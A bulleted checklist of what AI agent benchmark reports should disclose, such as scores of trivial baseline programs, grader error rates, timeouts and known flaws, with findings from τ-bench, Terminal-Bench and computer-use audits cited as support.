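- The scores of the always-silent, always-act and first-option programs under the official scoring rule. On τ-bench, a program that did nothing beat a real agent.
- The date of the last replay and the number of scenarios that failed it. Outside changes had broken 12 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks within months.
- Crashes and timeouts, counted separately from deliberate silence. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on the repaired Terminal-Bench had hit the time limit, and a grader could easily record such a run as a decision to stay silent.
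- The error rate in a random sample of both passes and failures, with logs of everything the agent saw. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots in their computer-use audit, the number of wrongly rejected successes that the two judge models found fell from 14 to 8 and from 10 to 6.
- Everything the agent could look up during the test. In a subset of Frontier Science runs, those that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403.
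- The annotators' agreement and the share of decision points that call for action, since a different share can reverse the order of two agents.
- Scores with and without disputed scenarios, and the number removed at each level of difficulty. Most of the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench were hard ones.
- Known weaknesses that the builders couldn't fix. Zhu and colleagues found that eight of their ten benchmarks came with no such admission.
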